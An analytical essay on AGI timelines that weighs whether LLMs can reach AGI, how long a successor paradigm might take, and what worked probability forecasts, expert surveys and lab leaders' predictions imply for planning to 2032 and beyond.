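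Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six that tracked a product's overall performance. AGI is closer to overall performance than to a single feature. The study's two AI trends, the rating of the best chess programs and image recognition, also had no jump of more than ten years. Even AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the image recognition trend, although that trend was just two years long.

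These counts favour Christiano, but they give the odds for an average year in an average trend, and the question here is what happens after a new method arrives. The first non-stop Atlantic flight is the most instructive case. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range from 1903, but none could cross the ocean without stopping until 1919, so they had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing. When Alcock and Brown flew across that year, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. People who followed the progress of aeroplanes could have foreseen this jump years earlier, even though it looked sudden in the record.

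A successor to LLMs could behave the same way, improving steadily at robot tasks or toy problems until it passed LLMs at an important task. Progress would then be gradual, as Christiano expects, but the last stretch would be short, as Byrnes expects. Forecasters would get more warning from following alternatives to LLMs than from LLM benchmarks.

### Would a successor start where LLMs stopped?

Alexander expects LLMs' successor to pick up where they stop and improve at the same rate. If so, he argues on Astral Codex Ten, extrapolating LLM progress gives roughly the right date for AGI even if LLMs never get there.

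The claim about the starting point is partly true because labs won't adopt a method until it does at least as well as LLMs at something valuable. Every successor will therefore appear to start at about the level of LLMs or above it. Similarly, AlphaGo's first published version was rated about 1,200 points above the older program Crazy Stone, according to DeepMind (2017). But a successor could match LLMs at one task without having their knowledge of law, medicine and programming. It can get that breadth in four ways.

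A new AI system could build on LLMs in four ways. It can keep an LLM's weights, as reasoning models did and most kinds of continual learning could, provided that the new learning doesn't damage what the model already knows. It can retrain on the same data, which suits any network that learns from text and costs about as much as one large training run. It can learn from an LLM's answers, although this passes on only what the LLM can already do. Or it can use an LLM as a tool, as people do, once it understands enough language to ask sensible questions and judge the replies. A system that can do none of these has to learn from scratch, and LLM progress helps it only through the chips, money and researchers that LLMs have attracted.

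The claim about the rate has less support. Growth in compute drove much of LLMs' progress, and if scaling ended because of poor returns, the successor might get far less of that growth. But new methods often improve faster than old ones, as reasoning models did. Grace found that in the AI Impacts study, 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply had a jump at the same time. After the new superconductors of the late 1980s, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. A successor would also have many easy improvements that nobody had tried, so progress faster than LLMs' seems more likely than the same rate, at least for the first year or two.

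The wait could be as short as Byrnes expects even if Alexander is right. LLMs already prove famous conjectures and do much of the programming at leading labs. If they lacked only one ability, such as learning over months of work, a method that added it without losing the others could produce AGI within months.

The ranges below are rough judgements of the time to AGI after the method's first valuable result that LLMs can't match. They apply only if the method does lead to AGI, and they exclude any time spent waiting for new kinds of chip.

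| Kind of successor | What it can take from LLMs | Time to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing ability to existing models | Weights, data and software | A few months to 3 years |
| New network trained on text | Data, software and later training stages | 1 to 5 years |
| Learns mainly from video or experience | LLMs as teachers and tools | 2 to 10 years |
| Algorithm modelled on the brain | LLMs as tools | Under 1 year to 5 years |

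For the brain-like algorithm, the low end of the range is Byrnes's estimate, and the high end allows for the inefficient first versions that Greenblatt expects. Systems that learn from video or experience have the widest range because their first useful results will probably come in robotics, where a machine can be very valuable but still very far from doing a lawyer's or a scientist's job.

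## How much would a change of paradigm delay AGI?

If LLMs fall short of AGI, finding and developing a successor could easily take eight to eleven years longer than reaching AGI with LLMs would have. A forecaster shouldn't add the full delay to a forecast, because LLMs may be enough. The possibility that they won't be moves a middle estimate by a couple of years, but it can move the late end of the range by decades.

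### A worked forecast

Consider the chance of AGI by the end of 2032, six years after the end of 2026. It has two parts:

P(AGI by 2032) = p·q + (1 − p)·r

Here p is the chance that LLMs, including those with additions such as better memory, are enough to reach AGI. If they are, q is the chance that AGI arrives by the deadline. If they aren't, r is the chance that a successor produces AGI by then.

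The inputs here are illustrative. Let p be 60% and q 80%. For r, suppose that scaling up a successor and developing it into AGI takes two years, so that somebody has to find it within four. Lindy's law, which uses only the age of the last paradigm, gives 4/(9 + 4), or 31%, for a transformer that is nine years old. The total is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.31 ≈ 60%

Byrnes's own guess gives a lower r. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from mid-2025, he says AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, but adds "who knows really". His range runs from mid-2030 to mid-2050. If the probability is spread evenly over those 20 years, two and a half of which fall before the end of 2032, r is 12.5% and the total is 53%.

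| Chance that LLMs suffice | Total if r is 31% (Lindy's law) | Total if r is 12.5% (Byrnes's range) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 33% |
| 0% | 31% | 12.5% |

The chance that LLMs suffice matters most, mainly because informed people disagree widely about it. Raising it from 30% to 90% adds 29 points to the Lindy total. Raising q from 60% to 95% moves the total from 48% to 69%, and raising r from 12.5% to 50% moves it from 53% to 68%. Development time matters less. The total would be 62% if development took one year instead of two, and 55% if it took four. For Byrnes, who thinks LLMs will never be enough, the forecast equals r.

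Estimating the delay also requires an assumption about when AGI would arrive if LLMs suffice. Suppose that in this case AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and an 80% chance overall of arriving by the end of 2032. If LLMs don't suffice, suppose the search for a new paradigm follows Lindy's law and development takes two years.

| Chance that LLMs suffice | Year when AGI becomes 50% likely | Year when AGI becomes 90% likely |
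|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2029 | 2035 |
| 60% | 2031 | 2055 |
| 30% | 2033 | 2082 |
| 0% | 2037 | 2109 |

If a successor is certainly needed, the middle date moves from 2029 to 2037, a delay of about eight years. With Byrnes's range in place of Lindy's law, the middle date is 2040 and the delay is 11 years. But someone who gives LLMs a 60% chance of reaching AGI should move their middle date less than two years later, and their 90% date about 20 years later. The latest dates in the table are too late to take literally, since Lindy's law doesn't account for the growing number of researchers or for help from AI. Even with a more realistic model of the search, though, two people could agree that AGI will probably arrive around 2030 and still disagree by a generation about how late it might be.

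### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires the chance of finding a successor in the cases where LLMs fall short, but the 31% from Lindy's law is an average over all cases. The two could be quite different. The 31% may be too high if LLMs turn out to lack some ability, because years of well-funded research have already failed to find what would supply it. But if LLMs fall short only narrowly, they could do much of the research on their own replacement, and 31% may be too low.

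Suppose, again for illustration, that narrow and wide misses are equally likely, and that r is 55% after a narrow miss and 10% after a wide one. The average r is 32.5%, so the total barely changes. But a forecaster who had used 31% for every case, and then saw LLMs stall far from AGI, should lower r to about 10%.

The search for a new paradigm and its development are also connected. A lab might both find and develop an addition like continual learning within a couple of years. A cortex-like algorithm could take decades to find but then, if Byrnes is right, less than two years to reach superintelligence. A collapse in AI investment or an agreement to pause would delay both LLMs and their successors, so q and r would fall together.

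If the next advance as big as the transformer has only a 50% chance of being the one AGI needs, r falls to about 15% and the total falls to 54%.

### Do researchers think current methods are enough?

The most quoted evidence on p is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

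The 24% is a share of people, not the probability that LLMs suffice. Someone who gave current approaches a 40% chance would have answered "unlikely". If the doubters put the chance at 25% on average and everyone else put it at 75%, the overall average would be 37%. Using 37% in the formula gives a total of 49%.

The wording matters even more, because "scaling up" seems to exclude new components, and a researcher could reject it while expecting an LLM with continual learning to reach AGI. Genewein and colleagues hold roughly this view. They think the present recipe is insufficient but may develop fairly smoothly into AGI as researchers add components. The survey is also old for this field, since its respondents had seen little of what reasoning models could do.

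Larger surveys have asked about dates instead of methods. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. Sarma and colleagues point out that framing such a question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. That shift exceeds the whole delay in the worked example, so these surveys can't show how long a delay researchers expect from a change of method.

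In spring 2026, a more recent Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The panel defined AGI as AI that does better than the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

Groups like these have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18. This is a good reason to raise p and q,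 but it has little bearing on r, because all the progress Todd scored came from LLMs and nobody has a track record of forecasting their replacement.

### Forecasters who expect AGI within three years

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed of the short-timeline forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

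Most of their methods extend a recent trend. Extending the improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try, in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher between July and September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Fitting an exponential curve to employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. These extrapolations would reflect a limit to LLM scaling only after it had started to slow the trends.

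The project's main model has a similar blind spot. It estimates how much effective compute AI will need to take over coding, and uses that to predict when this will happen. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they originally based this requirement on the length of task that AI can complete, but didn't know what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. If none were, a steady exponential trend would never reach the requirement, which is how a missing ability would appear in the model. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. That is easier to relate to AI taking over coding, but it still assumes that the trend continues until that point.

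A forecast this short leaves people almost no time to find a successor to LLMs. By Lindy's law, the chance of finding one between the update in November 2026 and the end of 2027 is about 11%, not counting the time to develop it, so nearly all of the 35–65% has to come from LLMs. The paradigm could still change within the forecast if LLMs became superhuman researchers and found the next method themselves, but they would have to reach that level without whatever the next method supplies.

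The forecasts have also moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November he thought one would likely arrive in 2027, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people are only now making updates they should have made months earlier.

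Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Legg was also among the researchers who wrote with Genewein that the present recipe is widely thought insufficient. These positions are consistent only if he expects the missing parts to be additions to LLMs and to arrive within about a year.

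Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives a slightly longer forecast. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) reports that in October 2026 he predicted AGI in two to three years. He sets a high standard for AGI, proposing to test whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. That would require forming new concepts, one of the abilities that researchers at his own company suspect LLMs may lack.

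He assumes that a new idea will probably arrive in time. In 2025 he said that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. In April 2026 he named compute as the largest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). If he meant breakthroughs as large as the transformer, Lindy's law gives only a 25% chance of one within three years. So he must expect smaller breakthroughs, or know of some that are already well advanced. As the head of a leading lab, he might well know of such work, but outsiders can't check.

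In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that LLMs would be slow to replace workers because they can't learn on the job, and guessed that in about 2032 AI would learn a job as easily as a person does. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's earlier forecast was more useful than most because it named the obstacle and gave a date for overcoming it, so events could prove it wrong.

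### Is AGI by 2032 almost impossible?

The most confident case against AGI by 2032 appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, where its author put the chance at well under 0.1%. The argument has two stages, which match the two halves of the formula. The first is that LLMs won't scale to AGI because they mostly memorise, do poorly at real work and are running out of data. The second is that even if somebody found a better paradigm soon, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI in seven years.

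Some of the first stage no longer holds. The author thought LLMs were sure to fail at video games they had never seen, and noted that they had produced no new scientific discoveries or theoretical insights. LLMs have since mastered the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and proved several famous conjectures. They still aren't AGI, and the author's strict definition, which requires a system to learn from as few examples as a person needs, can justify a low number, but hardly one this low.

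Byrnes, who agrees that LLMs won't reach AGI, objected to the second stage. He asked readers to imagine hearing in 2018 that a method from one or two obscure papers would, within seven years, pass doctoral exams in every field and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That would have sounded absurd, but it happened. He added that researchers now have far more compute and better software than they had in 2018. He also pointed out that somebody could have conceived the right paradigm ten years earlier without anyone noticing, so part of the delay may already have passed. He wouldn't have replied if the post had said "under 20%" instead of "under 0.1%".

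The author answered that seven years of work on LLMs had not produced AGI. Even people with short timelines expected it to take another two to seven years, so by their own estimates the path from LLMs to AGI would take nine to 14 years in total. Other advances took longer. It took about 40 years to get from backpropagation to AlexNet, and 73 to get from the first mathematical model of a neural network to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol.

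This is a good reply to anyone who thinks seven years is the normal time. LLMs took nine years from the transformer paper to reach their present level, so a successor developing at the same pace would need to have started by 2023 to get as far by 2032. But this doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Under Lindy's law, the chance of finding a successor within four years would be that low only if the field had gone about 4,000 years without an advance. The author was also only a little over 95% confident in the figure. If there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, and the true chance in that case is 10%, the overall chance is at least 0.5%.

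A LessWrong discussion produced a more useful estimate for a forecast without LLMs. One commenter said that a training run with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime had recently become cheap, at about $200,000, and would probably cost around $30,000 in another five years. If AGI becomes possible once many researchers can afford to experiment at that scale, it is unusually likely to arrive in the next decade. The commenter thought this could justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Another participant asked why the comparison should be with one lifetime rather than all of evolution, which involved far more computation. The commenter replied that evolution was very inefficient, but agreed that both comparisons deserved some weight.

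Byrnes's range also gives 25% for its first ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 16% over six years, which would make the total in the worked example 54%. The two estimates aren't independent, because both depend partly on how much computation a brain does. Still, 10% to 30% seems a sensible range for r, and 0.1% is far outside it.

### Planning without a date

If true changes of paradigm are as unpredictable as Genewein and colleagues think, any detailed forecast beyond one is almost uninformative, though they add that this is no reason to dismiss the possibility of such a change. At its most extreme, their view would allow r to be anything from 0 to 100%. With the other inputs unchanged, the total would then lie between 48% and 88%, or between 72% and 82% if p were 90%. Not knowing what might succeed LLMs therefore adds limited uncertainty to a forecast for 2032 as long as LLMs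 seem likely to suffice, but would add much more if they stalled.

Their point also applies more to what a successor will be like than to when it will come. Past advances give at least a rough idea of how often big ones arrive, but almost no indication of how much compute the next one will need, who will own it or what it will be bad at. These details matter more than the date for many plans.

Rules based on compute might not cover a new paradigm. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the brain-like system that Byrnes expects would need only about one two-thousandth of that. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a system once the method is known, so knowing where the big data centres are would help governments only slightly. He also worries that campaigns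 against LLMs give cover to researchers trying to build something more powerful. Someone who thinks he is probably wrong could still want at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on the size of a training run.

Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for serious possibilities in AGI forecasts the way defence planners prepare for contingencies, without first agreeing on their probability. They want governments to choose in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. These events are useful warning signs if LLMs keep improving, but a successor from a small laboratory might not produce either until very late, so governments would need other warning signs for it.

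They also separate decisions by how much each depends on the timeline. Investment in innovation can go ahead regardless, while help for displaced workers can follow what happens in the labour market. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. In the worked example, with a 60% chance that LLMs suffice, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving after 2032 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2055, so a plan that covers only the next few years would leave out a large part of the risk.
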